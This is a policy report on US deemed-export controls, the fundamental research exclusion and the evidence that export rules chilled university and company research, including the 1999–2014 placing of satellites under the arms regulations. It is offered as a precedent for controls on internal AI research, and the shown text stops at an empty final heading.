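# Deemed-Export Rules and the Chilling of Research: What the Record Says About Controls on Internal AI Research

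## What deemed exports, the research exclusion and chilling effects are

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) do much of their research with their own models, often unreleased ones, and publish only part of what they learn. Proposals to control this internal research by law include limiting who may see a model and having the government review planned work. An obvious objection is that uncertainty about what the rules allow would lead researchers to drop legitimate, useful projects and able people to take jobs elsewhere. There is little direct experience of such controls, so the objection rests largely on precedent.

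US export controls are the closest precedent. For decades they have governed what a laboratory in the United States may show its own foreign staff and students, as well as what it ships abroad. They exempt research intended for publication, so they cover much unpublished company work but not most university results. Universities and companies have long complained that they lose research because of the rules. How far those complaints support the objection depends on what the law requires of a laboratory and what one counts as lost research.

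### The deemed-export rule

Export controls let the government require a license before an item, or knowledge about it, goes to another country. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The State Department administers the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) for military items.

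Under the EAR, exports include shipments out of the country and releases of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States (Bureau of Industry and Security, *§ 734.13 Export*, 2016). The second kind is called a deemed export, since nothing crosses a border. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee, which advised the Secretary of Commerce, says in *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007) that the rule exists because someone who learns something in the United States can easily carry it abroad.

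Each word of the definition has its own legal meaning. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.15 Release* (2016) says a "release" happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals the technology, or when people exchange the technology in speech or writing. Walking past a machine is not a release if seeing it reveals nothing controlled. Using a password to give a colleague access to controlled files requires the same authorization as handing over the files.

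The United States Code's *Export Control Reform*, the chapter that contains the 2018 export-control statute, defines "technology" as information, written down or not, that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. The EAR defines these terms broadly. The version that the Deemed Export Advisory Committee reproduced in 2007 counted every stage before serial production as "development", including design research. The definition of "use" was narrower, and a dispute over laboratory equipment between 2004 and 2007 concerned how to interpret it. The deemed-export rule covers source code, the form of a program that people read and edit, but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. A foreign employee can therefore run a compiled program without a deemed export taking place, although explaining to that employee how it works may be one.

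A "foreign person" is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a protected individual such as a refugee. Students and employees on temporary visas are foreign persons however long they have lived in the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule does not apply to naturalized citizens, wherever they were born.

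The last element is the destination, which BIS takes to be the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency." Whether the release needs a license depends on where the technology falls on the Commerce Control List, the schedule of items that BIS controls, and on how the rules treat that country. Much technology needs no license for many countries. The committee noted that licensing officers often returned applications because no license was required for that technology and nationality. When a license is required, whoever releases the technology, usually an employer or a university, must get it, not the recipient.

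The arms rules, known as the ITAR, work the same way but cover more. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.50 Export* (2022), releasing technical data about military items to a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export, and performing a "defense service" for a foreign person, in the United States or abroad, is also an export. Under the ITAR, a release counts as an export to every country whose citizenship the person holds or has ever held. Suppose an engineer was born an Iranian citizen, later became a Canadian citizen and now works in Texas on a visa. A release to that engineer is an export to Canada under the EAR, but to both Canada and Iran under the ITAR.

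According to the committee, in 2007 the United States was the only country in the multilateral export-control arrangements that licensed deemed exports. The others relied on visa checks, intelligence and commercial secrecy law. A researcher deterred by the US rule could therefore have done the same work in an allied country without facing a similar rule, which matters for any claim that the rule drove work away.

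### Where the rule came from

Accounts of the rule's origin differ. The committee traced it to the Export Administration Act of 1979. The Association of American Universities' *Science and Security Resources* (2020) states that deemed exports entered the regulations in 1994. Both dates have some basis, but neither marks the start of the practice.

The 1979 Act gave the Commerce Department its authority over dual-use exports but did not spell out a deemed-export rule. It did not define "export" until Congress added a definition in July 1985, according to the amendment notes to the United States Code's *§2415. Definitions* (2014). That definition covered a transfer inside the country only if it went to an embassy or affiliate of a controlled country, or if it was made with the knowledge or intent that the goods or technology would go on to an unauthorized recipient. It would not cover a professor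 who shows a chip design to a foreign student and expects the student to stay in Ohio. The deemed-export rule applies regardless of knowledge or intent and depends instead on the student's nationality and immigration status.

The explicit text of the deemed-export rule dates from March 22, 1994. The Bureau of Export Administration, the predecessor of BIS, presented the rule in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1994) as codifying a "long standing interpretation" and put it into force the same day, without asking for public comment. The bureau's description alone would be weak evidence that the interpretation was long standing, because the Act let it skip a proposed version only if the rule imposed no new control.

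An older document supports it, however. CREN's *General License GTDA* (1990), which an academic computer network circulated to its members, reproduces a 1989 Commerce Department rule with official questions and answers. In one, a manufacturer asks whether a factory tour that includes foreign nationals is an export. The department answers that it is, though a general license covers tours that are truly open to the public. In another, a scientist asks about a foreign graduate student in the laboratory, and the department answers that no individual license is necessary so long as the research is "fundamental." That answer makes sense only if sharing knowledge with the student already counted as an export.

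The authority for the rule dates from 1979, the practice from 1989 at the latest, and the express wording from 1994. The Act lapsed in August 2001, after which the regulations continued under the President's emergency powers. Congress did not add releases to foreign persons inside the country to the statutory definition of "export" until 2018. 1994 is a poor dividing line for a before-and-after comparison of the rule's effects, because laboratories were already working under the interpretation by then.

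### The fundamental research exclusion

Taken alone, the rule would require a university to check the nationality of everyone in a seminar on semiconductors. An exclusion for fundamental research prevents this. It grew out of a dispute in the early 1980s over how the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology. Some people suspected open laboratories and journals. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, president emeritus of Cornell University. The Corson report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), concluded that a significant transfer of technology had occurred through many routes, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to it.

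President Reagan turned that conclusion into policy on September 21, 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The results were to stay unrestricted as far as possible. Where national security required controls on federally funded work, the government was to classify it, and work it did not classify was to be open.

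The directive ruled out other restrictions on unclassified federally funded research "except as provided in applicable U.S. statutes," an exception that includes export-control law. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a contemporary article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, found a loophole for the administration in both the directive and the memorandum circulated to the Cabinet with it. Universities still use the directive as their reference point, and Condoleezza Rice, then National Security Advisor, reaffirmed it in November 2001.

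For a laboratory, the relevant rule is section 734.8 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. It excludes technology and software from the regulations altogether if they arise from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish them. The test of intent is whether the researchers are free to publish without restriction. Research meant for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it, according to the Bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

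The exclusion therefore protects results before they appear in print. In the 1989 questions and answers, a professor who is about to host a prominent Soviet expert on ceramics and composite materials asks whether discussing unpublished findings in those fields requires a license. The department answers that it probably does not, if the work was done at the university without contract controls. It adds that the professor should expect someone to debrief the visitor afterwards about anything of military value.

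A laboratory can lose this protection through the terms it agrees to with a sponsor. Under Section 734.8, a sponsor's review of a manuscript leaves the protection in place only if its purpose is to protect patent rights, with no more than a temporary delay, or to catch confidential information that the sponsor supplied. (Federal laboratories may use their own release procedures.) Under the 1989 guidance, research stopped being fundamental if the sponsor would consider whether to keep the new results as trade secrets, even if it would need the researcher's cooperation to do so.

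A project can also lose the exclusion by limiting who may take part. Berkeley Lab's *fundamental research exclusion exemption* requires that the researchers have accepted no citizenship-based restrictions on the team. Oregon State University's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* warns investigators that limiting foreign nationals on a project to satisfy a sponsor can destroy the exclusion and expose both the investigator and the university to penalties. A scientist who agrees to such a limit out of caution may therefore bring the project under the rules the limit was meant to satisfy. Under the EAR, however, results of government-funded work with specific security controls still qualify if the researchers have satisfied the controls and are then free to publish. A contract clause that merely mentions export law does not affect the exclusion, and results that lose their status regain it when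 the restrictions on them end.

The exclusion covers the results of research but not the controlled items and information used to produce them. A controlled manual, a confidential design file from a supplier or a restricted piece of software keeps its status in an open laboratory. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* tells staff that the protection does not automatically extend to equipment, materials, software or proprietary information they receive or use. The burden can be large. The National Academies' *Export Controls* (2016) estimates that a major research university may own 100,000 or more instruments. The university must often judge for itself which of them, or which of their manuals and specifications, the control lists cover. If one is on a list, the university can keep some or all of its foreign students away from it, apply for a license or buy an inferior substitute.

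Company research can qualify as fundamental research under the EAR, and the comparison with AI companies depends on this. The current definition mentions no type of institution, and a note to section 734.8 refers expressly to companies that decide to restrict their results. The 1989 rule included a paragraph on corporate research, and its guidance identified fundamental research by the freedom and intent to publish, wherever the research takes place. In the guidance's example, a physicist who works on high-powered lasers in a corporation's central laboratory wants to compare results with a visiting colleague from the East Bloc. The physicist probably needs a license while the company may still withhold the results, but needs none once the company has cleared them for release without restriction or delay, even if they have not yet been published.

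The ITAR give companies no such route. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.34 Public domain* (2022) limits the exclusion to research at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States. Even universities may have less freedom under the ITAR than under the EAR. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* cautions that unpublished results may not count as public under the ITAR until the responsible agency approves their release. The National Academies wrote in 2016 that the exclusion does not cover industry or national laboratories. That is right for the ITAR but too strong for the EAR, though it fairly describes practice in firms that don't publish their results. Under the EAR, an AI company can rely on the exclusion for a method it publishes but not for research it keeps internal. How the rules treat that internal research depends on whether the technology is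 on the control list.

### One project, three researchers

Suppose a company laboratory is working on a new kind of chip, and the technology is on the Commerce Control List and needs a license for export to India. The team has three members: a US citizen, a permanent resident who is a citizen of India, and an Indian citizen on a work visa. The company never needs a deemed-export license to share anything with the first two, but it may need one to share the chip technology with the third.

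The project starts with an equipment supplier's confidential manual, which contains controlled technology. The manual is an input to the research, so the exclusion does not apply, and the company needs a license before showing it to the visa holder. The two colleagues can read the manual immediately, but they cannot explain it to the visa holder until the company has the license, because a conversation also counts as a release.

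The team then produces its own design data, which the company has left it free to publish. Nobody needs a license to share this data, so the visa holder can see every result the day it comes in, months before a paper exists. Once the paper is published, its contents are open to everyone, including people in India.

The paper attracts customers, and the managers decide to keep the improved version of the chip as a trade secret. That decision brings the improved version under the EAR. The company must now get a license before it releases any more of the secret work to the visa holder, who may have invented part of it. The earlier access was lawful because the restriction had not yet begun, and the published paper stays unrestricted. If the visa holder becomes a permanent resident the following year, the company no longer needs a license to share the same work with them.

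A company cannot claim the research exclusion under the ITAR. If the chip had been a military item covered by those rules, the visa holder would have needed authorization at the middle stage for the team's own unpublished data as well.

### What would count as a chilling effect

People say a rule has a chilling effect when it stops more than it forbids. To weigh evidence, this report uses the term more narrowly, for cases where people abandon or avoid lawful work because they fear breaking a rule or cannot easily be sure they would not. Anyone who alleges a chilling effect has to identify particular work and show that it was lawful, that somebody abandoned or avoided it, and that the rule was the reason.

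The chip project illustrates what this leaves out. If the visa holder waits outside the secret work until a license arrives, that is the rule's intended effect, not a side effect, even if one thinks the restriction foolish. If the company pays a lawyer to classify the technology and the work goes ahead two months late, that is a compliance cost. A chilling effect occurs when the company, unsure when a result becomes proprietary, also keeps the visa holder off the publishable research or never starts that research.

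The National Academies made much the same distinction in 2016. They described the administrative load on universities, including export-control officers, outside counsel and staff training, but said the "chilling atmosphere" around heavily controlled fields such as space research was more important. Some researchers, and sometimes their administrations, had given up projects rather than face the complexity and delay of licensing.

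That last group is a borderline case. A scientist who knows a license is necessary, but drops the project because applying takes too long, is not confused about the law and may not be afraid of it. It seems reasonable to count the project as chilled if the government would have granted the license, because the public then lost work that nobody in government wanted to stop. But the remedy differs from the one for confusion, because faster licensing would save this project and clearer rules would do little for it.

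Four kinds of observation come up most often as evidence. None of them proves a chilling effect by itself.

| Observation | Points to a chilling effect when | Has another explanation when |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned project | The work needed no license, or needed one that the government would have granted | The government refused the license, or the money ran out |
| Refused grant or contract | The university could not tell whether the terms would cost it the exclusion | The terms plainly required secrecy, and the university rejects secret research on principle |
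| Changed hiring | An employer passes over foreign applicants for work that the rules leave free | An employer keeps a visa holder away from controlled technology until a license arrives |
| Unpublished results | Authors hold back findings that they were free to publish | A company keeps a trade secret for commercial reasons |

Unpublished results need particular care, because the exclusion gives a laboratory that wants to stay clear of the EAR a reason to publish more. University scientists want to publish anyway, but this incentive conflicts with the needs of a company whose business depends on keeping its methods secret. Evidence about publishing in one setting may therefore not transfer to the other.

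Causation is the hardest part to establish. Abandoned projects leave few records, and the National Academies conceded that the loss was difficult to document; their chapter gives no count of them. Those best placed to report such losses are often university administrators and companies who want looser rules. Their testimony can show that chilling happens, especially when they name the project and the provision that stopped it, but not how common it is. Estimating that requires a comparison, such as the same field before and after a rule changed, or a controlled field beside a similar uncontrolled one.

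## Satellites under arms rules and university space science, 1999–2014

Space science offers something close to the before-and-after comparison needed to show whether export controls chill research. In March 1999 the US government moved satellites from the Commerce Department's dual-use rules to the State Department's arms rules, and in 2014 it moved most of them back. University scientists complained throughout those years, and some named the missions and people affected. Their experience is also relevant to unpublished company research, because the fundamental research exclusion protected much less of their work than they were used to.

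### How satellites became munitions

In October 1998 the U.S. Congress, in *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522*, moved every satellite and related item on the Commerce Control List to the United States Munitions List, the list of items that the ITAR cover. American companies had been launching satellites on Chinese rockets, and some of their engineers had helped investigate launch failures in China. The reason for the transfer, which did not involve universities, was concern that American involvement in China's commercial space sector benefited its military space and missile programs, as the Arms Control Association reported in *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department*.

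The move shifted export decisions from Commerce to State and changed how quickly they were made. Commerce weighed economic interests alongside security and had 90 days to act, according to the association. State looked mainly at security and foreign policy, had no deadline and assigned fewer people to the work.

The State Department's *Amendments to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1999) listed scientific, research and experimental satellites by name, alongside communications satellites. It also covered their specially designed parts, ground control stations and technical data, but left the International Space Station under the Commerce Department's control. Robert Bigelow, whose company was developing inflatable space habitats, complained in 2008 that the rules covered an aluminum stand that would have passed for a coffee table if turned upside down. The House Committee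 on Science and Technology's *Impacts of U.S. Export Control Policies on Science and Technology Activities* (2009) recounts that two security officers had to guard the stand around the clock at the launch base in Russia. David Garner, a retired Air Force colonel who helped write the satellite rules, later said that the drafters never intended to cover almost every satellite system and component, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* (2009).

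Universities and the State Department disagreed about whether the 1999 transfer of satellites to arms rules included research satellites. The Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), an association of research universities, told its members that Congress had transferred all satellites, and COGR specifically counted research satellites and their scientific payloads among them. In the Federal Register (2002), the State Department answered that the transfer affected only commercial communications satellites and that the department had long controlled scientific ones. The 1999 notice gives some support to each side. Its title mentions only commercial communications satellites, but its text announces coverage of all other spacecraft as well.

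The dispute complicates any comparison of university research before and after 1999. If the State Department was right, the law on scientific satellites had hardly changed, but universities, NASA and contractors gave it more attention. Projects lost because of that added attention would be strong evidence of a chilling effect, but they would be of little use in judging what happens when a government tightens a rule.

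### What the research exclusion left uncovered

The State Department maintained that it did not regulate fundamental research at universities. But space scientists ran into the rules at several points because they build machines and attach them to other people's spacecraft.

One difficulty was the hardware itself. COGR's *Summary of ITAR Dilemma* (2001) reports that at least one government agency considered a university's scientific instrument to fall outside the exclusion because it was equipment, not a research result. The agency also reasoned that the instrument was part of a spacecraft system, which the munitions list covered, because it would fly on a satellite. The universities replied that President Reagan's 1985 directive protected the conduct of research as well as its results. The EAR exclusion does not cover hardware either, but the ITAR were harsher because the munitions list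 named all spacecraft and their specially designed parts, however simple or civilian.

Technical data caused problems even when the university meant to publish everything. Suppose a university team is designing an instrument for a company's satellite. The team needs to know where to put the bolt holes, which connectors to use and how large the instrument can be. Satellite and launch companies told universities that this "form, fit, function" data might be export-controlled, in which case a foreign student designing the instrument might need a license to see it. The company could not avoid this by allowing its data to be published, as it might have under the EAR, because the ITAR exclusion was open only to universities.

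Scientists also had to consider "defense services", for which the EAR have no general counterpart. The term covers assistance to a foreign person, including training, in designing, building, testing, repairing or using a military item. Because research satellites were on the munitions list, helping a foreign team build one could be a defense service. The State Department specified that the American party needed an approved agreement first, even if all the information it used was in the public domain. An American physicist who used only a published textbook to show Danish colleagues how to shield a detector might therefore need the government's permission.

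COGR also worried that accepting export restrictions and obtaining an ITAR license might weaken a university's claim that the work was fundamental research. A cautious university therefore had a reason to turn a project down rather than apply for a license.

### Cases from the first two years

In February 2001 COGR gave its members *Examples of University Problems* (2001), a list of projects that had run into trouble. The list is a set of anecdotes, which COGR presented as "The University Position". Most of them don't name the university, but they are specific about what went wrong.

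| Project | Obstacle | Effect by February 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity Probe B, a NASA-funded satellite to test general relativity | NASA marked a Chinese postdoc's software and report as ITAR-controlled | Staffing: the postdoc needed a license to read NASA's comments on the postdoc's own work |
| Devices for growing cells on the International Space Station | A defense contractor learned that a key researcher was Canadian | Staffing: the contractor told the university that the researcher must stop work |
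| Satellite readings of the moon's phases for the Egyptian government, worth about $3 million | The university had concerns about the ITAR | Stopped: the university declined the contract |
| A doctoral student's small satellite | The ITAR did not seem to permit a free launch that a Russian institution had offered | Stalled: no launch, and a private one would cost $500,000 to $2 million |
| A hybrid rocket fuel that a Turkish graduate student had developed | The sponsor insisted on a license for information it gave the student | Stalled: the university thought it unrealistic to seek licenses or use only US citizens |
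| A NASA-funded international exploration mission | The university could not assure a scientist that a trip to help a late European partner needed no license | Delay threatened, at $1 million a month |

The Egyptian contract is the clearest case of chilling. The university gave up the work because of its concerns, though the government had not refused a license. Approval was at least plausible, since the State Department's 1999 notice counted Egypt among the major non-NATO allies. The contractor in the space station case may have been overcautious, because the same notice had left the station itself under Commerce Department control. The student satellite is harder to classify. Its design was on the web and its parts came from a consumer electronics store, so a Russian launch would have revealed little. But Congress had deliberately placed special controls on launches outside allied countries,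 so a student who could not use such a launch was constrained by the rule itself rather than by a misunderstanding of it.

COGR also blamed officials for some of the confusion. It reported that people at NASA and the State Department seemed unaware of the research exemption, and that some NASA staff thought they had to enforce rules they did not understand. Organizers closed scientific meetings to foreigners even though, according to attendees, everything discussed was already in the literature.

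In 2001 House appropriators wrote that uncertainty about the rules had delayed vital research and that universities had turned down contracts in some instances, though they gave no count (AIP, *ITAR Regulation of Research Satellites Generates Concern*, 2001). Both chambers complained that the clarification they had asked for the year before had not appeared.

### The 2002 exemption for universities

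The clarification came on March 29, 2002. The State Department let accredited American universities export articles made only for fundamental research, and provide some related defense services, without a license. It set these conditions in the Federal Register:

- The recipient had to be a university or a government-backed research center in NATO, a major non-NATO ally, the European Union or the European Space Agency, and everyone involved had to be a national of one of those countries.
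- The university had to publish all the information about the article, including its design, and all the results.
- If the article was leaving the country for good, it had to fly on a satellite devoted to fundamental research, launched from one of those countries and by their nationals.
- The defense services could consist only of discussions about assembling the article or fitting it into a scientific satellite.

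Under these conditions, the exemption left out much of what scientists had complained about. A German institute with one Chinese or Indian doctoral student on the project did not qualify. The exemption did not cover help with fitting a satellite to its rocket, or any technical data that the ITAR otherwise controlled, so the company's bolt-hole drawing was still a problem. It also excluded anything classed as "significant military equipment", and in 1999 the department had classed manufacturing data for all spacecraft that way. Taken literally, the two rules excluded unpublished manufacturing data for even a purely scientific satellite.

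Researchers were also unsure how to apply the exclusion. Finarelli and Alexander (2008), who summarized a workshop on the subject for the National Research Council, reported that people did not know whether results had to be already published or only intended for publication. Many space projects included companies and other partners that were not accredited universities and so appeared to fall outside the exclusion. Because some violations were crimes, institutions tended to read the rules conservatively and often took on burdens that may have been unnecessary.

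### The 2008 workshop report and later testimony

NASA's associate administrator for science, Mary Cleave, had requested the workshop in November 2006. More than 60 people attended it in Washington in September 2007, including scientists, university export officers and officials from the State and Commerce Departments. They worked through case studies and tried to separate problems caused by the regulations from problems caused by misunderstanding them. *Space Science and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* summarizes the discussion. Finarelli and Alexander did not present it as a consensus, and it was not a survey.

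The House Committee on Science and Technology drew on the report for a hearing in February 2009. By its account, uncertainty could lead universities to pass up projects that required ITAR licenses or to keep foreign researchers and students off them. Some professors had begun to "dumb down" their courses to avoid discussing their own research. That fits the narrow definition of chilling well, because the ITAR expressly exclude general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in universities, and much of a lecture is likely to cover such principles. The workshop report does not establish how many professors did this.

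Participants said that the cost and delay of licensing, and other countries' reluctance to submit to American rules, were making the United States a less desirable partner.

Individual scientists gave more specific examples. Steven Squyres of Cornell University, who led the science team for NASA's Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, told Congress in March 2008 that the mission had turned away students and postdocs from Denmark and Canada because of the ITAR. The mission went ahead with different people. Claude Canizares, the vice president for research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described two more cases at the 2009 hearing (*Testimony of Claude R. Canizares*, 2009). In one, an MIT group had abandoned a productive international space astronomy mission the year before, and the foreign partners continued without it. In the other, the leader of a major NASA mission waited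 18 months for an agreement that would let her French graduate student use Mars data on a NASA computer.

These are anecdotes, but senior scientists with first-hand or close knowledge told them publicly. Denmark, Canada and France all belong to NATO, so the 2002 exemption was evidently not enough even for the countries it was meant to favor. The government would probably have approved most of these people eventually, so excluding them did harm with little security benefit.

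It is less clear how typical the cases were. Canizares spoke of "hundreds of such stories" and cited both the workshop and the National Academies' 2009 report on export controls, but the three sources are not independent, because he had helped plan the workshop and contributed to the report. An 18-month wait was also far longer than usual for an ordinary license. Government auditors cited by the House committee found that the State Department's median processing time had doubled from 13 days in 2002 to 26 days in 2006, with a backlog of more than 10,000 cases. Agreements to discuss controlled technology with foreigners were a separate category, and they had also come to take longer to obtain.

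The 102 members of the Universities Space Research Association voted unanimously for ITAR reform in 2008, according to its president, Tarantino, in *ITAR Harms Science*. The vote shows that universities widely shared the grievance, but it doesn't measure how much research they lost.

### Satellite makers and their market share

The American share of world satellite manufacturing fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 52% in 1999–2001 and 42% in 2002–2006, according to industry data that the Defense Department used in a 2007 assessment. American manufacturers' average yearly revenue fell from $6.6 billion to $5.5 billion and then $4.2 billion over the same periods. If both sets of figures describe the same market, it stayed at roughly $10 billion a year, so American companies were losing sales to foreign rivals and not just suffering from a general decline in demand.

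There is good evidence that export controls caused some of this. European companies began to sell satellites and parts as "ITAR-free", meaning that they contained nothing American that was subject to the US rules. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the French manufacturer Alcatel adopted this policy for communications satellites in 2002 and launched its first ITAR-free satellite on a Chinese rocket in April 2005. In Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008), an American executive complained that foreign competitors could use China's cheap Long March rockets. US controls kept American parts off Chinese launches, so American makers could not use these rockets. Faster licensing would not have removed that handicap, because it came from the ban itself.

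But other causes must explain part of the decline. A large satellite takes years to build, so companies had probably won many of their 1999–2001 sales before the transfer. The U.S. share may also have been unusually high at the starting point, because American companies delivered most of the Iridium telephone satellites in 1997 and 1998. European manufacturers were improving too, from delivering smaller, shorter-lived satellites than the Americans at the time of the transfer to equal ones within a decade. The controls gave European manufacturers a reason to develop their own parts, but their governments also wanted an independent space industry.

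Companies estimated smaller losses than the market-share figures suggest. In the 2007 assessment, they estimated that ITAR licensing lost them $588 million a year in sales between 2003 and 2006, or about 1% of American space revenue. That is about a quarter of the $2.4 billion fall in yearly manufacturing revenue since the late 1990s. The comparison is rough because the estimate covers the whole space industry and may count some sales twice, but leaves out opportunities that companies never pursued.

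Such opportunities may have been common. Half the companies surveyed had not applied for export licenses because of real or perceived problems with the process, and some had withdrawn from foreign markets. This is the closest thing to a count of chilled activity from the period, though it counts companies rather than projects and concerns sales more than research. Compliance cost small suppliers nearly eight times as much as it cost the major companies, relative to their foreign sales.

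### The return to Commerce control

By 2009 even defenders of the China restrictions accepted that the rules needed reform. Representative Dana Rohrabacher, who objected to a European operator's plan to launch on Chinese rockets, said so at the House hearing (Rohrabacher, 2009). The disagreement was over how to loosen the rules for allies without letting American parts be launched from China.

In December 2012, Congress repealed the 1998 transfer and gave the president back the power to decide which department controlled satellites, SpaceNews reported. The president could not use that power for exports to China, North Korea and certain other countries, according to *Satellite Controls* (Liang, 2012). *ITAR Amendment* (Cowing, 2013) reproduces the State Department's May 2013 proposal for a narrower satellite category and a new definition of "defense service". The State and Commerce departments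 completed the change in 2014 by moving most commercial and scientific satellites, with their parts and technical data, to the Commerce Control List. Satellites with military or intelligence functions stayed on the munitions list.

This change brought most university satellite research under the EAR's wider exclusion. Helping a foreign colleague design an ordinary scientific satellite was no longer a defense service, but helping to fit one to a rocket still was. Commerce still requires licenses for many exports of satellites and satellite technology. NASA continues to brief mission proposal teams on both sets of rules, including deemed exports and defense services.

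The effect on research is harder to establish. Before 2014, universities gave examples of projects they had given up but no yearly counts, so there is no baseline for measuring a recovery. The two departments have since revised the space rules, and Akin Gump's *First Significant Changes in Over a Decade to US Export Controls* describes the revision as a response to the National Space Council's aim of a globally competitive industry.

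Complaints from universities have also continued. *New AIAA Position Paper on ITAR Reforms*, published in Aerospace America by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, blames regulatory confusion for strict limits on foreign students, for faculty who hold back and for projects that never start. These complaints are much the same as those made in 2001, and again there is no count of cases. They do not prove that the 2014 reform failed, because the institute is concerned with all of aerospace education, which includes rockets, and rockets stayed on the munitions list.

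## The 2004–2007 attempt to extend licensing to laboratory equipment

While space scientists struggled with the arms rules, most other university laboratories paid little attention to the Commerce Department's export rules. Those rules excluded their results as fundamental research, and many scientists assumed that the exclusion also covered their instruments. In March 2004 the department's inspector general recommended two changes that would have required licenses for much routine laboratory work. Universities predicted that foreign students would go elsewhere and that some scientists would abandon their research. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the changes in 2006, so nobody could test the predictions.

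### The inspector general's report

Congress had ordered yearly reviews through 2007 of how well export controls kept sensitive technology from countries of concern. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General produced *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004) as part of these reviews. Inspectors visited nine major universities, interviewed staff at three technology companies and two defense contractors, and examined two of the department's scientific agencies.

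Most of the university and agency officials they met had never considered that teaching a foreign colleague to use a machine might be a deemed export. Others believed that the exclusion covered such teaching if the research was fundamental. BIS held that the exclusion covered what the research produced, but not the technology for using controlled equipment. A rule can't deter people who don't know about it, so the openness of these laboratories before 2004 is poor evidence that the rule was harmless.

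The inspectors found a five-axis machine tool at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. Tools of this kind can make missile parts as well as civilian goods. Only two employees, both US citizens, had permission to operate it. But the machine shop was open during working hours to everyone in that laboratory, including about 45 foreign guest researchers, and the operating manual lay on a cabinet across from the machine. The inspectors did not establish that any guest researcher had read the manual.

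Whether technology required a license depended partly on the meaning of "use," which the EAR defined as "operation, installation (including on-site installation), maintenance (checking), repair, overhaul and refurbishing." Some senior BIS licensing officials took the "and" literally, so that technology counted as "use" technology only if it covered all six activities. The inspector general wanted to replace "and" with "or," so that any one activity would be enough.

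There were good arguments for the change. One person in a laboratory would rarely do all six activities, so the "and" reading left almost nothing there to control. Two of the four international groups that coordinate export controls joined the terms in their definitions with "or" or simply listed them. The Defense Department office that helped review license applications read the definition as "and/or", and BIS could find no document showing what the drafters had meant. At the end of the review, senior BIS officials agreed that the definition should be read as "and/or". *Export Controls and Universities* (Hardy, 2004) reports that Commerce was considering such a rule by November 2004.

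### One fermenter and one student

A fermenter is a tank in which biologists grow microbes. Someone could also use one to grow germs for a weapon, so the Commerce Control List covered the technology for fermenters that hold 20 liters or more. Two of the nine universities the inspectors visited had fermenters of 250 and 300 liters. Such facilities were usually open to any student, researcher or employee.

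Suppose a doctoral student on a visa wants to grow a harmless bacterium in a 250-liter tank for a paper. The manufacturer's manual is confidential, and releasing the technology in it to a national of the student's country requires a license. A technician who has read the manual spends an afternoon teaching the student to set the temperature, start the stirrer and draw samples.

The student has learned to operate the fermenter but not to install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish it. The university needs no license under the "and" reading, but under the "or" reading the lesson releases "use" technology and requires a license beforehand. The student's plan to publish makes no difference, because BIS took the exclusion to cover results and not the equipment used to produce them. Much of the protection that scientists credited to the exclusion therefore came from the "and".

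Even with "or", the university would have needed no license for a lesson that conveyed only public information. According to COGR, the association of research universities, BIS had advised in December 2004 that technology supplied with equipment openly sold to the public is itself public. But COGR added that many advanced instruments come with proprietary manuals, which don't meet that test.

### Country of birth

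In the other proposal, the inspector general wanted employers and universities to apply for a license whenever a foreign person had been born in a country for which the technology needed one, even if the person had since become a citizen of another country. The State Department had urged BIS in 1998 to consider place of birth, arguing that people from states that sponsor terrorism might travel on European passports.

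The two proposals would have reinforced each other. Suppose the student at the fermenter was born in India but is now a Canadian citizen, and the technology needs a license for India but not for Canada. The university would have needed a license to teach the lesson only if both changes were adopted. With only the change to "or", it could still have treated the student as Canadian, and with only the birth test, the lesson would still not have counted as "use".

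BIS approved 78 of 107 license applications for Iranian and Iraqi nationals between fiscal year 2000 and June 2003, despite a general policy of refusing exports to Iran and Iraq. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General also objected to that approval rate. If BIS had followed all of the office's advice, some people born in Iran could have lost access altogether.

The inspectors also worried that researchers could qualify for the exclusion by saying they intended to publish, let a foreign student take part, and then decide not to publish. Permanent residents, whom the rule exempted, could carry controlled technology to their home countries on a visit. Critics later pointed out that the inspector general had documented no illegal transfer of "use" technology to a foreign national in any federal, university or company laboratory.

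That criticism has limited force, however, because such transfers are hard to detect. In a 2006 report to Congress, quoted by the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, the government's counterintelligence office said it believed that a significant amount of protected technology left the country this way each year. Prosecutors had tried only one case, and the office said this was because no goods visibly move. The security benefit of the proposals was therefore about as uncertain as their cost.

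### The Defense Department's contract clause

The Defense Department's inspector general found a related problem among contractors. A company developing missile sensors had let a South African national work on two projects whose technology required a license for South Africa. The company said it had relied on its contracts to identify controlled technology, but one contract identified none and the other cited only the law on arms exports. The Commerce and Defense inspectors general and four others published a joint review in April 2004, the Offices of Inspector General's *Interagency Review of Foreign National Access to Export-Controlled Technology* (2004).

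In July 2005 the Defense Department proposed a contract clause on export-controlled work. It would have required contractors, including universities, to give foreign nationals special badges and to do controlled work in separate areas. The department later dropped both requirements.

### What universities predicted

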